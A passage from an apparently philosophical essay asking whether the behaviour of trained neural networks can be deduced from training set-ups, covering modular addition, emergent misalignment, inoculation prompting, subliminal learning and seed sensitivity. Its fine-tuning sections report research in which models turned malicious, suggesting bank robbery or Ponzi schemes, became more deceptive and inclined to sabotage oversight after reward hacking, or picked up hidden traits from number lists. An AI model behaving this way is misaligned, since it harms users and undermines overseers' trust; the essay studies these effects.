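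*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects to this line of work because an analysis that begins by rewriting the weights as a sum of waves of different frequencies assumes that frequencies matter to the task. This assumption makes no premise false, because any list of p numbers can be written as such a sum. But the theorist had to know the answer to choose the right description. The paper instead tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training questions, for a two-layer network trained on data with some wrong answers.

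### The clock and the pizza

If training always led to the same algorithm, the task and the learning rule might be enough to deduce it. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for modular addition. In the clock, which Nanda's group discovered, the network adds the angles of the two numbers on the circle, whereas in the pizza it averages their positions.

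With p = 5 and k = 1, the midpoint between 3 (at 216°) and 4 (at 288°) lies at 252°. Doubling this gives 504°, or 144°, which is again the angle for 2. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a circle of radius 1, it is 0.81 for 3 and 4 but only 0.31 for 0 and 2. So a pizza network, unlike the clock, gives the right answer a weaker score when the numbers are nearly opposite each other. It needs other frequencies to compensate.

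The algorithm a transformer learns depends on how freely its attention can vary with the input and on hyperparameters such as width. Deducing that a network uses the clock algorithm therefore requires premises about these details. The weaker conclusion that each unit uses a single frequency is compatible with both algorithms.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clock and pizza networks share one algorithm after all, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Remainders of 2 and 3, for example, identify 8. In a pizza network with p = 59, the units with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so a unit active for one number is also active for the numbers 4 above and below it. These units narrow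 the answer down to roughly every fourth number. Units with other frequencies narrow it down to other sets of numbers, and only one answer is in every set. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

These two claims are compatible. Clock and pizza networks combine frequencies in the same way, but differ in how the units with one frequency compute the angle of the sum. So whether training has a unique result depends partly on how detailed the description is. A less detailed description is easier to derive for many networks at once, but it omits differences that affect behaviour, such as the pizza network's weak scores for nearly opposite numbers.

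### Proofs about trained networks

Another way to check a proposed algorithm is to use it in a proof about a particular network, as Gross and colleagues did for transformers that return the largest number. Nanda's group had left a gap here, because they knew what the ReLU layer computed but not how its units did so. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues filled the gap for pizza networks. If the midpoint lies in direction θ, a unit with a preferred direction φ returns an amount proportional to ReLU(cos(θ − φ)). The next layer multiplies this by a weight proportional to cos 2φ. Adding up many units whose preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle approximates an integral:

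∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ cos 2θ

The layer therefore doubles the angle, which is the step the pizza algorithm needs. Each unit supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Mathematicians can bound the error of such estimates, so one can bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

Researchers have also studied networks that learn other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling five cards. There are 120 shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs to combine. Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to this case. It implies that each unit should use a single "irreducible representation", the counterpart of a frequency, which agrees with what Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had observed in trained networks.

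Researchers agreed about the features but proposed competing algorithms for how the networks use them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found further structure and turned their explanation into a proof. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, and computing the guarantee was about three times faster than checking a network's answer to every question. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. A correct theorem about which features training produces can therefore leave much of the algorithm unexplained. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may also be incomplete, or the proof may set too low a bound on their accuracy.

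### Theorems that came after the discovery

Researchers found the algorithm by inspecting a trained network before anyone proved the theorems. Gromov cites a 2022 post in which Nanda and Tom Lieberum had already described the algorithm. On Hempel's account, this order doesn't prevent the theorems from being explanatory.

The theorems give weaker support to the hope of deriving unknown algorithms because they were proved after the algorithm was discovered. Squaring units and the cubic penalty make the proofs tractable, but someone who didn't already know the algorithm would have less reason to trust that a result for squaring units also holds for a transformer. Still, the derivations have consequences that went beyond the original discovery, such as the exact size of the largest margin and the order in which a network learns frequencies of different strengths. Experiments that could have contradicted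 these consequences did not.

### What carries over to language models

Kunin and colleagues cite two studies that found similar periodic features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. These features may be useful for ordinary addition because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so computing it is modular addition with p = 10.

The derivations themselves don't carry over to language models. Morwani's and Kunin's proofs require one hidden layer of squaring units and a complete table in which every question counts equally. A language model has many layers, is trained on text in which sums are scattered unevenly, and learns arithmetic along with everything else. Its loss also usually falls smoothly rather than in visible steps, although Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could consist of many small steps. Nanda and colleagues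 say that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that the quantities they tracked apply only to small networks on this one task.

Modular addition also had two advantages that a trait such as sycophancy lacks. Every question has an exact right answer, and the mathematics of waves was already available, so Nanda's group could recognise trigonometric identities in the periodic weights they saw.

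## Could surprising results of fine-tuning have been derived in advance?

The theorems about modular addition came too late to predict the algorithm. According to Hempel's symmetry thesis, if a training set-up explains a learned behaviour by deduction, someone who knew the premises beforehand could have predicted the behaviour. Prediction is therefore a test of such explanations, and fine-tuning provides good test cases because its results have surprised researchers several times. In fine-tuning, the training set-up includes the weights of an existing model instead of random initial weights.

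### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also produces it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one set of answers, and asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in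 every domain led to broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The generalisation "training on harmful answers makes a model broadly misaligned" has exceptions, so it is not a strict law. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment can also arise without training on harmful answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder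 solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

Reading the data does not seem to be enough to predict these results. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators could effectively predict a dataset's unintended effects before training.

### The "persona" explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of a large stock, in this case 2.1 million. Their method had three steps:

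1. Record how active each feature is on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 with the most relevant increases.
2. Add each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and see whether the model becomes misaligned.
3. Subtract the direction from the activations of the misaligned models, and see whether they recover.

Ten features passed these tests. The researchers called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. They concluded that the model had learned about malicious characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made it act like one. Reasoning models that they had rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for instance a "bad boy persona".

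Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The explanation can be written as an argument:

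1. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the toxic persona feature more active.
2. When this feature is more active, GPT-4o gives more malicious answers.
3. Therefore, GPT-4o gives more malicious answers after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The steering experiments support the second premise well. The first premise most needs explaining, but it describes an effect of training that researchers observed only afterwards. The argument therefore explains the trained model's general behaviour better than it explains why training produced that behaviour. Neither premise is a law in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, since both refer to a feature of one model. Results from other models suggest a wider generalisation, that language models acquire features for malicious characters and that these features affect their answers, but we can't deduce from it which datasets will strengthen those features.

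The feature has some predictive use, since Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes revealed misalignment before their test questions did. But this requires some fine-tuning to have taken place, so it isn't a prediction from the training set-up.

### Is the broad change easier to learn?

Another possible explanation is that becoming generally malicious is an easier way to reduce the loss than learning only to write bad code. To illustrate, suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is g × a + c on coding questions and g × a on all others. The weight a controls a general tendency, c controls one specific to code, and g measures how strongly changing a affects the existing model's answers. Both weights start at 0, and training on bad code pushes the tendency on coding questions towards 1.

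1. The loss is ½(1 − g × a − c)².
2. Each step of gradient descent changes a by g times as much as c, so a always equals g × c.
3. Training ends when g² × c + c = 1. At that point c is 1/(g² + 1) and g × a is g²/(g² + 1).

The tendency to misbehave on questions absent from the training data ends up at 0.9 when g = 3, but at only 0.1 when g = ⅓. The data and the learning rule are the same in both cases, so deducing how far the misbehaviour spreads also requires knowing g, which depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

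This derivation has the form Hempel wanted and uses the same empirical law as the other derivations from training. But it is only an illustration, because a real model has a vast number of features and nobody has measured a quantity like g for GPT-4o.

Some indirect evidence supports the hypothesis. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one fine-tuning run towards a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss, as we would expect if the broad solution is easier to reach, although a different search might have found a narrow one. They could also use the activations that the test questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The missing premises may therefore be partly measurable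 in advance.

### The same answers under a different prompt

Tan and colleagues showed that the outcome of training can change even if the answers in the data stay the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions, half with answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated conversational questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, they placed the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples and left the French ones alone. When questioned without the instruction, the resulting model never answered in Spanish. Placing an equivalent instruction before the French examples had the opposite result.

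This method is called inoculation prompting. It can also separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, adding an instruction to speak Spanish during training produced a model that answered in English but still often used capitals.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three datasets that normally cause it. The resulting models were much less misaligned when tested without that sentence. The prompt's meaning matters, since a prompt that described subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a very similar one that did not mention them failed.

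In both the ordinary run and the inoculated run, training taught the model to answer half of the questions in Spanish, but only one of the resulting models speaks Spanish without being asked. A description of the trained behaviour therefore doesn't entail how the model will behave elsewhere. The premises must also include, at least, the prompts used in training.

The effect of a prompt depends on what the model already associates with it, so the result of fine-tuning cannot be derived from the prompts and answers alone. Tan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

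Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt which already brings out a trait makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the calculation with g = 3, suppose the prompt by itself raises the tendency to misbehave to 0.9. Training then has to add only 0.1, of which the general tendency supplies 0.09. Once the prompt is removed, the model's tendency to misbehave on other questions is therefore 0.09 instead of 0.9.

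But the same calculation gives a tendency of only 0.1 on coding questions without the prompt, whereas the inoculated models kept the narrow habits they had learned, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues think these habits may have survived because the prompt concerned malice in general rather than the narrow habit. If so, a derivation would need separate quantities for malice and insecure code. They also found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned, which they call mysterious.

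*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether the size of the effect is predictable. It measured how strongly an instruction brought out traits such as playfulness and brevity in the original model, and these measurements predicted how training under the instruction would change the traits. In one case, an instruction brought out more of a trait than the training rewarded, and training then reduced the trait. The calculation gives the same result. If the prompt raises the tendency to 1.2, training has to remove 0.2, and the general tendency falls to −0.18.

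### A theorem about subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an even stranger effect, called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists acquires the trait, even though the lists never mention cats. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Before training, the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. This figure was 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher and 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving one.

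Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why something like this can happen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights θ₀. The argument then has five steps:

1. The teacher takes a small step of gradient descent on its own task, whose loss is L. Its weights change by Δ = −η₁∇L(θ₀), where η₁ is its learning rate.
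2. This changes the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs by about JΔ. The table J lists how fast each of these outputs changes with each weight at θ₀.
3. The student takes a step with learning rate η₂ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's on those inputs. Because the student is still at θ₀, the difference is JΔ, so its weights change by δ = η₂JᵀJΔ.
4. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up gives δ · Δ = η₂|JΔ|². A square is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction.
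5. The teacher moved down the slope of L. A sufficiently small student step therefore also lowers L, unless |JΔ|² is zero.

Suppose there are two weights, and the teacher's step raises the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The student copies only one output, the first weight minus the second, which has risen by 0.2 in the teacher. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The second weight has moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the sum in step 4 is still positive, at 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the teacher's learning rate was 0.1, the student's step lowers the teacher's loss by about 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

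If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ, because it also depends on the two starting points. The student's J is different too. The expression in step 4 is then no longer a square, so the student's step can point in any direction relative to the teacher's.

Li and colleagues tested this on small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Besides the ten outputs for the digits, each network had extra outputs that stood for nothing. One network, the teacher, learned to recognise digits in the usual way, which changed its extra outputs as a side effect. Another, the student, learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs, and only on random noise. The student recognised 75.16% of digits if it had started with the teacher's initial weights, but 9.52%, about chance, if it had started with different ones. Accuracy was also at chance when the researchers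 allowed only the weights leading directly to the extra outputs to change, which indicates that the shared hidden layer transmits the ability.

This theorem is the closest this area has to a deduction of a surprising behaviour from the training set-up. Its premises don't mention digits or cats, and it covers any network whose outputs change smoothly enough with its weights. It also has a clear bridge principle, that the student acquires the teacher's trait to the extent that it lowers the teacher's loss. Someone who knew the theorem could have predicted that the student's first step would not make it worse at recognising digits.

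### What the theorem leaves to experiment

The theorem covers only a single small step, after which the teacher and student no longer share the same weights. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens later in training, using a digit network with three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student's steps pointed partly in the direction that improved digit recognition about 78% of the time. The agreement was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), but it added up to an average accuracy of 55.28%. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student copied the extra outputs just as well as before. The premise that the agreement lasts is therefore well supported in this case, but it comes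 from measurement. The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the effect, and final accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% between random seeds.

The effect on the student can be zero if the outputs it copies don't reflect what the teacher has learned. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The student copied only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. A small plain network acquired the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, but two small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, acquired essentially none of it.

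The experiments on language models fit the theorem's assumptions less closely. In many of them, the teacher is an ordinary model with a prompt telling it to love cats. Its weights are unchanged, so Δ is zero and the theorem implies nothing about the student. Applying the theorem would require the additional premise that a prompt changes the teacher's outputs in much the same way as a small change in weights would.

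The learning rule is different too, since the theorem is about plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined three language models and found no subliminal learning when training adjusted all the weights. Plain gradient descent didn't produce it either, even in runs with a comparably low loss. The effect appeared with Adam, a rule that adapts the step size for each weight, and with LoRA, a method that freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. These results don't contradict the theorem, since an effect can exist and be too small to notice, but they show that the proof doesn't cover whatever makes the effect large in language models.

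In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect first grows and then shrinks as the LoRA addition gets larger. The effect also depends on the prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", compared with 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt.

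A shared starting point is not always necessary, either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports subliminal learning between models with different initial weights, training texts, sizes and architectures. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving Qwen model named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same numbers did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. Other tests found no transfer between different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to other questions made a Qwen student about 17 percentage points better at counting letters, but did not improve a Nemotron student.

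The theorem gives a sufficient condition for the student to move in the teacher's direction, so transfer without that condition doesn't refute it. But someone who treated the theorem as the whole explanation would have wrongly predicted that the Llama model would learn nothing about cats.

### Forecasts made before training

In 2026, researchers began to test directly whether anyone can predict the side effects of fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents over 5,000 questions built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by more than harmless training would. The answer was yes for about 22% of the test questions.

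Chen and colleagues score forecasters mainly by AUROC. This is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that is to undergo fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| The best of 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.653 |
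| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four measurements | 0.785 |
| A formula that combines the four measurements | 0.801 |

The four measurements are how often the failure increased in other runs, how consistently the data encourage it, how broadly they encourage any misbehaviour, and how often the model already shows the failure. A language model produces the second and third by reading the data. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. The formula was right 69.7% of the time on a test set where half the answers were yes. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 48.8% and 51.0%, no better than guessing.

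The results cover only datasets of 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. The formula also predicts failures without explaining much about them. It summarises how often failures followed certain ratings in past runs, and one of its inputs is a language model's assessment of the data. If a failure occurs after the formula gave it a 70% probability, we still want to know why data with that rating have that effect.

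Other work forecasts how well training will go rather than what the model will do elsewhere. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a fine-tuned model's performance from features of the dataset and a short trial run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed language models the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

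### Missing premises

A defender of deductive-nomological explanation can reply, as in the case of the mayor's paresis, that these failures show only that people lacked some of the premises. This fairly describes the forecasting tests. When Chen and colleagues asked leading models directly for predictions, they provided 100 training examples and a short description of the model being fine-tuned, but not its weights. Tan's experiments suggest that the outcome depends on facts that such a description omits.

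However, this reply is always available, since one can attribute any failed prediction to an unknown premise. It becomes convincing only when someone identifies the premise, measures it before training and predicts the result. That has happened in a few cases. How strongly a prompt brings out a trait predicts the effect of inoculation, and shared initial weights predict subliminal learning in small networks. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on a model that learned the identification codes of some biological terms by fine-tuning. The model also began to give the right codes for 5.8% of the terms that were not in the fine-tuning data. It was much more likely to do so for terms whose code it had occasionally produced before fine-tuning, when the researchers sampled its answers with a lot of randomness.

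All these premises concern the state of the model before fine-tuning, which a description of the data leaves out. But most of them support only a correlation, and the one theorem among them gives only the direction of a single step. For emergent misalignment, researchers found the persona features by comparing models before and after training, so they have yet to show that the features could have served as premises beforehand. Some researchers have started trying to predict behaviour before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues describe work by Leon Bergen and colleagues, who use sparse autoencoders to predict which behaviours a dataset will induce. The method in *From Data to Behavior* averages the activations that the training data produce and adds the result to the original model's forward pass, to see how its behaviour changes before any weights are updated.

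## Is the obstacle chance, sensitivity or the cost of computation?

People who fail to predict a result of fine-tuning can blame a missing premise, but they can make sure they have every premise by rerunning the training. They need the same code, data, random seed and any starting weights, and a computer that does the same arithmetic in the same order. The second run produces the same weights as the first, and the behaviour follows from the weights. If this is an explanation, every training result has one, as long as someone kept the files needed to rerun it.

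Few people would be satisfied with a deductive-nomological explanation of a trained network's behaviour. They might complain that the calculation is too long, that tiny details determine the result, or that training is partly a matter of chance. These complaints have different consequences for what anyone can deduce.

### Running the training again

The rerun of training can be written as an argument that uses the same law as the calculation of a single output, which is that a working computer returns what its program's rules yield. The particular conditions are the training set-up and the details that affect rounding, and the conclusion is a list of weights. This argument meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions of adequacy.

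A second run repeats the event, as striking a second match repeats the lighting of the first, but it is also a calculation. A person could in principle do the same steps on paper, though not in practice, since training Chinchilla took roughly 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the facts about the system's parts, but only by simulating the system. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau 2008) describes such a simulation as "crawling the causal web", because it works through local interactions one after another. If the system includes chance events, the derivation also uses complete information about how each event turned out. For a training run, the random seed provides this information. Bedau notes that by "derive" he doesn't mean to invoke Hempel's account, since he accepts a looser notion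 of explanation, but a simulation of a deterministic program satisfies Hempel's stricter notion too.

On Bedau's view, rerunning the training program explains the weights in an especially complicated way. But the rerun doesn't show which features of the data mattered, and finding out what a different dataset would have produced requires running the program again on that dataset.

Some philosophers doubt that weak emergence is a fact about systems. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions an objection, made by Wilson among others, that "only by simulation" describes the limits of our knowledge. The objection matters for neural networks because training may have a shortcut that nobody has found.

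### Does training have shortcuts?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out their outcome in fewer steps than the processes themselves take. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates the opposite case with bacteria that divide in two once per generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, or about a billion for 30. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 30 steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the answer without going through the generations.

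It can be hard to tell whether a shortcut exists. Most of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets the colour of each cell from the three cells above it. According to Wolfram, one can learn the outcomes of a certain class of automata only by simulation, and Tabatabaei Ghomi gives rule 90 as an example of that class. Under this rule, a cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. Yet there is a shortcut when the pattern starts from a single black cell. After 1,024 steps, or any other power of two, exactly two cells are black, that many places to the left and right of the start.

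Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility limits prediction less than its name suggests. One definition uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But separate methods may still give the right answer for large groups of cases, and engineers set the number of training steps in advance, so they know whether a run will stop. Another definition calls a process irreducible if no faster algorithm gives its result. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even this rules out only predictions that are both long-term and perfectly precise. It does not rule out approximate predictions, and philosophers who insist on perfect precision must call practically every natural process unpredictable.

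No theorem shows that training an ordinary network is irreducible, and some results of training can clearly be predicted without running it. Formulas give the order in which a deep linear network learns categories, and in full-batch training the learning rate alone gives the approximate final sharpness. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, cite a finding by Stanislav Fort and colleagues that a linear kernel approximates the rest of training after a chaotic early phase, which would leave only the early phase to simulate.

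The need for simulation can be treated as a matter of degree. Bedau mentions a definition by Paul Hovda that measures the amount of simulation needed to derive a given fact. Deriving the exact weights of a language model may require simulating the whole training run, while deriving its approximate loss from a scaling law requires no simulation. The amount of computation required is therefore an obstacle to deriving some facts about a network but not others.

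### A hundred runs with the same test score

Someone who derives a network's loss may still not know how the network behaves, and an older experiment shows how large this gap can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

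On new questions of the same type as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of these questions. McCoy and colleagues then asked the networks questions with subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. A network scores 0% if it always answers yes when the second sentence uses only words from the first. This rule works well on the training data, which contain few examples for which it gives the wrong answer.

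*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 networks. The networks that relied on word overlap and the networks that used syntax lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Differences between seeds are sometimes an artefact of the test. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The researchers estimate that with unlimited test questions, these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from which questions happened to be in the test, but this effect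 can't account for a range from 0% to 66.2%.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term "underspecification" for cases where one training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in image recognition, medicine and language processing. For instance, image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had nearly the same accuracy on normal photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied much more.

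More recent work shows that the seed matters a great deal for some results and little for others. For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Learning followed a very similar course in all but a few outlier runs. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues studied tasks on which some seeds led to success and others to failure, with few results in between. As they made the networks larger, the proportion of successful seeds changed gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could have seen a sudden jump in ability.

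Underspecification limits deduction as a matter of logic, because premises that are true of two runs cannot entail something that is true of only one. McCoy's networks all had the same, or nearly the same, architecture, data, learning rule and ordinary test score, so these facts alone cannot entail any one network's score on swapped sentences.

### Two features that always agree

A small network shows how the random seed can determine what the training data do not. Suppose the network receives two features of a pair of sentences: x1 is 1 if the grammar supports the answer "yes", x2 is 1 if the words overlap, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data, the two features always agree. The network returns a1x1 + a2x2, where each strength a is the product of two weights that start small and equal, as in a deep linear network.

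1. If both features are 0, the output is 0 whatever the weights are. The network learns only from examples where both are 1, and its loss on these is ½(1 − a1 − a2)².
2. Under gradient flow, τ da1/dt = 2a1(1 − a1 − a2), and τ da2/dt = 2a2(1 − a1 − a2).
3. At any moment, both strengths therefore grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between them never changes.
4. Training ends when a1 + a2 = 1.

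If a1 starts at 0.009 and a2 at 0.001, they end training at 0.9 and 0.1. Given a pair of sentences that share their words but whose grammar does not support "yes", the network returns 0.1, which is close to the right answer, 0. If another seed swaps the starting values, the network returns 0.9. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, and no test in which the features agree could distinguish them.

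The derivation needs the ratio of the initial strengths as a premise, but it needs no simulation. The seed matters only because it fixes this ratio. Nobody knows the corresponding quantity for BERT, if there is a single one.

### When the result is settled

Kwok and colleagues measured how small a difference in weights can change the outcome of training. They trained an image classifier up to a certain point, copied it, altered the copy's weights, and trained both to the end with the same data in the same order and all other sources of randomness identical. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to produce two different networks. Alterations made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, made a measurable difference.

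Their main measure of difference was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises when one blends the weights of two networks in varying proportions. But two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. For example, a tiny network that returns uvx, with loss ½(1 − uv)², has no loss at u = v = 1 or at u = v = −1, and both settings give the same outputs. Their midpoint is u = v = 0, where the loss is ½. Kwok and colleagues therefore also tried to match the networks by reordering one network's hidden units, which leaves its outputs unchanged. The barriers did not shrink, and the networks' last hidden layers represented images differently. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks computed different functions, though they can't rule out that a better reordering would have removed the barriers.

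They named the effect after the butterfly of chaos theory, but the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, as a small error does in a simple chaotic system. The researchers don't yet know what drives the growth they measured. Some changes made training more stable, such as a wide, shallow architecture or a slower increase in the learning rate at the start. Even together, these did not remove the early sensitivity.

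Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights, but more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Among checkpoints of a BERT model saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the last was the most sensitive on two of five language tasks.

Sensitivity does not affect an exact rerun of training. An engineer can copy the initial weights exactly from a file, whereas meteorologists can't measure every movement of the air. The hardware also has to match, because the same kind of rounding differences that change a language model's answers also alter weights slightly during training.

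Sensitivity does threaten deduction from approximate premises. We can sometimes replace a false idealisation in a theory of training with a true premise that has a margin of error, but this works only if every case within the margin has the result to be explained. If changing one weight can change the result, even a narrow margin may include runs that end differently. This is a problem only for results that vary between runs. BERT's approximate score on the ordinary test, for example, did not depend on such small differences.

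### Why the seed tells us so little

Suppose that, with everything else fixed, training with seed 17 produces a network that uses syntax and training with seed 18 produces one that relies on word overlap. The seed is then one of Hempel's particular conditions, and the deduction requires it. Unlike the hex in the salt example, the seed also affects the result. But we learn little from being told that the network uses syntax because the seed was 17.

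One reason is that the number means nothing by itself. A generator turns it into initial weights and an order of examples, and a different generator would turn 17 into different ones. Nobody can infer the result for seed 19 from the result for seed 17. The premise supports claims about other cases only if somebody runs the program for each of them.

The value of an answer also depends on the question. Räz points out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, or why he ate an apple rather than some other food. He argues that explanations in machine learning can involve contrasts between models or datasets as well as between inputs. The seed is the only difference between the network with seed 17, which uses syntax, and the one with seed 18, which doesn't, so a correct explanation of why they differ has to start from the seed. But the seed is irrelevant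 if the question is why any network trained on these data would use syntax.

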